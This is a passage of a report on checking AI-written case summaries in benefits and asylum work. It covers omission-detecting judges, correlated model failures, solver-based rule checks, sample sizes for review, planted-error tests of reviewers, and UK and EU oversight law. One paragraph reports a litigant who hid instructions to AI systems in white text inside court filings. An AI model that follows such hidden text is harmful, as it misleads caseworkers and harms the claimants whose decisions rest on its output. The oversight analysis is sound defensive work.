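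An agency has no perfect copy of a note to compare it with, so it needs a judge that can detect whether a single note is missing something. The table shows how four judges performed.

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Simple, answers yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Fact by fact, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
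| Fact by fact, in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The simple judges barely distinguished the two kinds of note. Rewording the instructions, asking several times and optimising the prompt automatically mostly changed how often they flagged notes of either kind.

An omission leaves no text to point at, so the fact-by-fact judges break the question "Is anything missing?" into many narrow ones. The model lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. In the version with separate steps, it lists the facts without seeing the note and grades how serious it would be to lose each one. Software then flags the note if any critical fact is absent. When the researchers instead averaged the results for all the facts, complete notes scored 95.3% and notes with an omission scored 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. In that comparison, the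 average caught 7.6% of the omissions and the critical-fact rule caught 20.6%, with equally few false alarms.

If 100 of every 1,000 summaries contained an omission like the planted ones, the version with separate steps would flag about 25 of them, along with 24 complete summaries. The single prompt would flag 37 faulty summaries and 56 complete ones, missing the other 63 faulty summaries. Both did better on critical omissions, with the separate steps catching 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. The single prompt cost about 5 cents a note and the separate steps 45 cents, but only the separate steps identified the missing fact, which saves the caseworker from searching the whole file.

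Both versions almost always missed that a fact's main statement was missing when the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere. Of 57 such omissions, the separate steps caught none and the single prompt caught four.

The rates also changed on real notes from commercial products. The separate steps flagged 51.7% of notes with a known omission, but also 22.4% of notes in which a review had found no fault. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes leave out more facts than a note with one planted gap, so the judges had more to flag. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, it caught 32.2% of those with an omission, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. An agency would also have to set the threshold using its own summaries.

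A case summary should leave out most of the file, so the judge also needs to know which facts matter. When two leading models graded the importance of the same clinical details, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). Agreement was higher (0.66) in a test with written grading rules, but that test also used different models and details. If an agency based its grading rules on the law, a summary of the warehouse worker's claim would have a critical omission if it left out the complaint to the manager, but not if it left out the start date.

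### Finding errors that are on the page

Some models can find far more errors than specialists when the errors are in the text. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes a study that used invented cancer cases. In complex discharge summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the planted errors and OpenAI's o4-mini found 87.8%, while cancer specialists found 47.8% on average. Gemma 3 27B, which hospitals can run locally, found 35.6%.

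The errors included incorrect chemotherapy regimens and laboratory values that didn't fit the rest of the record. A reader can find such errors by knowing the drugs or by comparing two parts of the text. Noticing that a fact in a transcript is missing from the note is a different task, so the two studies don't conflict. The judges of clinical notes were also good at spotting wrong statements in the notes. For case files, the oncology result suggests that a strong model could catch a payment that doesn't match the income stated two pages earlier, but it is little evidence that the model would notice a missing payslip.

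The article doesn't report how often the models flagged correct text, though it mentions false alarms as a concern. That figure matters because a model could find every error by flagging everything. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence, with an error in only one note. A model got a pair right if it flagged the faulty note and did not flag the other. Tossing a coin for each note would get 25% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 15 models did worse.

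The models' F1 scores nevertheless looked moderate. If half the notes are faulty, a model that flags all of them has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 67%, even though it can't tell the faulty note from the correct one in any pair. In most of the pairs where a model flagged both notes, it had located the sentence with the error but also flagged the correct version. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, so the result is mainly a warning to agencies that run a small model on their own computers.

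On real documents, a checker can be useful despite many false alarms. Shen et al. (2026) had the model DeepSeek-R1 proofread emergency radiology reports. It found 117 true errors, and 56.5% of its flags were right, which implies about 90 false alarms. If a radiologist can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, finding those errors is probably worth the extra time.

### When two models miss the same thing

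A second model adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first. This is certain to happen when both receive the same incomplete input, as with the automated checks on the barring summaries. The second model should therefore receive the original file, or at least run its own search.

Using a judge from another company may not help with omissions. Fox and colleagues repeated two of their simple tests with a Gemini model and found the same gap, with scores of 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. On a smaller set of notes, more reasoning raised one simple judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but a fact-by-fact check without extra reasoning scored 0.79.

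Their results also show how much two different methods can overlap. The single prompt flagged notes with omissions from 77 of the 112 consultations, and the separate steps flagged them from 59. If the failures of the two methods were independent, both would fail on

112 × (35 ÷ 112) × (53 ÷ 112) ≈ 17 consultations.

Both checks actually failed on 28 consultations. Together they covered 84, only seven more than the single prompt alone. Some of the overlap arises because consultations differed in how many test notes they had and how hard those notes were. But an agency that assumed the checks failed independently would still overestimate the benefit of adding the second.

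### Testing decisions against coded rules

Software that applies coded rules can also check decisions an agency has already made. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) built a system that tests whether the reasons for a benefit decision are consistent with the law. They used CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, in which the county must send a notice explaining each decision.

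OpenAI's model o1 translates the regulations into logical rules, each linked to its source, and then translates the county's explanation into the same form. The system adds facts about the claimant, such as household size and income. A program called a solver then checks whether the rules, facts, explanation and outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it lists rules that conflict.

In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. His monthly income was $2,678.41, made up of $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, and the system used a limit of $2,082. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income rule.

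The researchers tested 50 cases this way, each with its real outcome and with the outcome reversed. The solver was right about 98% of the time. The system was worse at identifying the relevant regulation, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. Reversing the outcome makes the test easy, because an approval that cites excessive income contradicts itself. Many real errors are subtler, such as applying the right rule to the wrong month's pay.

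The result still depends on someone or something reading the file correctly. The man in San Diego received $900 in unemployment benefits every two weeks, which the county converted to a monthly amount. If a model recorded $900 as the monthly amount, his income would come to $1,628.11, and the solver would reject a correct explanation. In Dana Cole's claim, if a model recorded her take-home pay as gross pay, the solver would accept a supplement $330 too high. The CalFresh test provides little evidence of how often such misreadings would happen, because the researchers took the facts from appeal decisions, in which a judge had already sorted the evidence.

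Translating the law can also go wrong. The income rule in the example has no exception for households with an elderly or disabled member, although the appeal decision mentions one. Unless another rule in the system supplies the exception, the solver would accept the same explanation for a disabled claimant to whom the limit doesn't apply. Because o1 translates both the regulation and the county's explanation, it could misread both in the same way and make them appear to agree. Lawyers can at least check a coded rule once for use in every case, whereas each file needs a fresh reading.

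Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that a contradiction shows only that the county's explanation fails, because the claimant may still be ineligible for a reason the county didn't give. They also accept that code can't fully capture broad legal standards or discretion. "Good cause" for leaving a job is one such standard, so a solver could check whether the adjudicator addressed it but not whether she judged it well.

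### How many cases to review

A sampling check can show how many errors remain after all the other checks. If a share p of outputs contains an error and reviewers pick n outputs at random, the chance that none of the n has an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the agency needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

At an error rate of 1%, this gives 2.9957 ÷ 0.01005 ≈ 298.1, so the agency must review 299 cases. The last column of the table assumes reviewers notice only half the errors in the cases they review, which has the same effect as halving p.

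| Error rate | Cases to review | If reviewers notice half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

For small error rates, 3 ÷ p is a good approximation. A sample of this size can show that errors exist, but it gives only a rough estimate of how common they are. If reviewers found three errors in 299 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.9%. The calculation fails if the sample isn't random, and the main doubt about the Home Office's check of 203 asylum summaries is whether its sample was random.

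A single random sample can miss a serious problem in a small group of cases. Suppose 5% of an agency's files are hard because they are long, handwritten or contradictory, and the tool makes an error in 10% of the hard files and 0.5% of the others. The overall error rate is just under 1%, and hard files account for about half of all errors. But a random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 hard files, and there is a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) that none of those 15 would have an error.

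If the agency instead reviewed 150 hard files and 150 others, it could expect to find about 15 errors in the hard group. It would then have to weight the two results by each group's share of the caseload. With 15 errors among the hard files and one among the others, the estimated overall rate is

0.05 × (15 ÷ 150) + 0.95 × (1 ÷ 150) ≈ 1.1%

Simply dividing 16 errors by 300 files would give 5.3%, nearly five times too high.

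### Measuring the reviewers

Hopkins, who has worked in UK policing and investigations, argues in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* that an agency should find out whether its reviewers can catch realistic failures in their normal working conditions. To test this, the agency could plant errors in copies of finished cases and add the copies to the reviewers' queue. It would label them in its own system so that no planted error could reach a real decision.

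If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 72%. If the same reviewers find errors in 6% of live outputs, the true rate is probably closer to 6% ÷ 0.6, or 10%. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones and that the reviewers raise no false alarms. The agency should calculate separate rates for omissions and fabrications, since a reviewer could be much better at finding one than the other.

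Planting an omission takes more care than planting a false statement. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. An agency that skipped such checks could mark a reviewer down for not reporting an omission when the fact was still in the note.

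Review can also fail even when the reviewer is attentive. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who said he had removed invented cases from an AI draft, but the uncorrected version was filed with the court. Software can prevent this by attaching each approval to one version of a document. In Connecticut, a litigant hid instructions to AI systems in court filings, in tiny white text on a white background. That court was not using AI to decide the matter, but an agency's model given such a file would read text that the caseworker couldn't see. Agencies should therefore compare the text their software extracts with the visible page.

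### Showing claimants the summary

Consulting another source can reveal an error. In another case Hopkins describes, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. Opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies. For an asylum interview, the claimant is one such source.

If a summary mentions only one of a claimant's two arrests, a caseworker might have to reread 50 pages to notice, but the claimant could spot what's missing in a minute. Showing her the summary would help catch omissions, the errors that other checks are most likely to miss.

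Three barristers advised Open Rights Group on the Home Office's tools. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they concluded that fairness gives claimants a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and how, and to receive the summaries. They consider the argument strongest for interview summaries, because these contain sensitive information that the claimant is "well-placed to correct".

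There are practical objections:

- Many claimants would need a translation, which costs money and can add errors of its own.
- Waiting for replies would delay decisions, and a claimant who is traumatised or has no lawyer may not reply at all. Officials might then treat silence as agreement.
- A claimant may not know which facts matter in law, and could ask for dozens of harmless additions.
- Some replies would add new facts instead of correcting the summary, and the caseworker would have to tell the two apart.
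- Some files contain information that the person can't see, such as the name of someone who reported suspected abuse.

Most of these objections affect how an agency should share the summary with claimants more than whether it should. Claimants can already correct the record of their asylum interview, so the Home Office could send the summary with that record and ask them to point to any passage the summary leaves out or gets wrong. A reply that points to no passage would count as new evidence. The agency could also rule that a claimant's silence doesn't confirm the summary. The last objection is stronger, and in child-protection or barring cases it may mean that the claimant can see only part of the summary. Claimants also can't notice omissions from documents they have never seen, such as an employer's letter.

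A claimant would need the transcript as well as the summary to challenge a decision, because with only the summary she has no way to prove that it is incomplete. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. In the disputes that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence of how the system had treated them succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and which get access, so it doesn't show that access causes success.

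### What the law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
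- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

The article sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A warning about automation bias in a training course might satisfy the second item, although the trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that training alone doesn't prevent this bias. Regulators could cite the word "effectively" to ask for better evidence, such as detection rates for planted errors. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems.

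These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, changed the timetable. The new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding eligibility for public benefits and examining asylum claims, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Even then, some summarising tools may be exempt, because the Act excludes certain systems that only prepare material for an assessment and don't materially influence the outcome. A summary that leaves out the second arrest can clearly influence the outcome, though a supplier could argue that it is only preparation.

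The AI Act doesn't bind the Home Office, but UK data protection law does. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision is significant, the Home Office must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The limits are stricter when the decision relies on sensitive data such as religion or political opinions, which asylum interviews often cover.

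The Act doesn't specify how much of a file someone must read for their involvement to be meaningful. It only requires agencies to consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript and uses the summary as a reminder is clearly involved, but this is much less clear for one who reads only the summary and approves the outcome it suggests.

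If the caseworker's involvement is meaningful, the extra safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply, but other duties do. EIN reports that the barristers also relied on data protection duties of accuracy, transparency and access, and on the public law rule that a decision-maker must consider all the relevant evidence. So if the summary leaves out the second arrest and the caseworker refuses the claim without reading the transcript, she may have acted unlawfully even though she made the decision herself.
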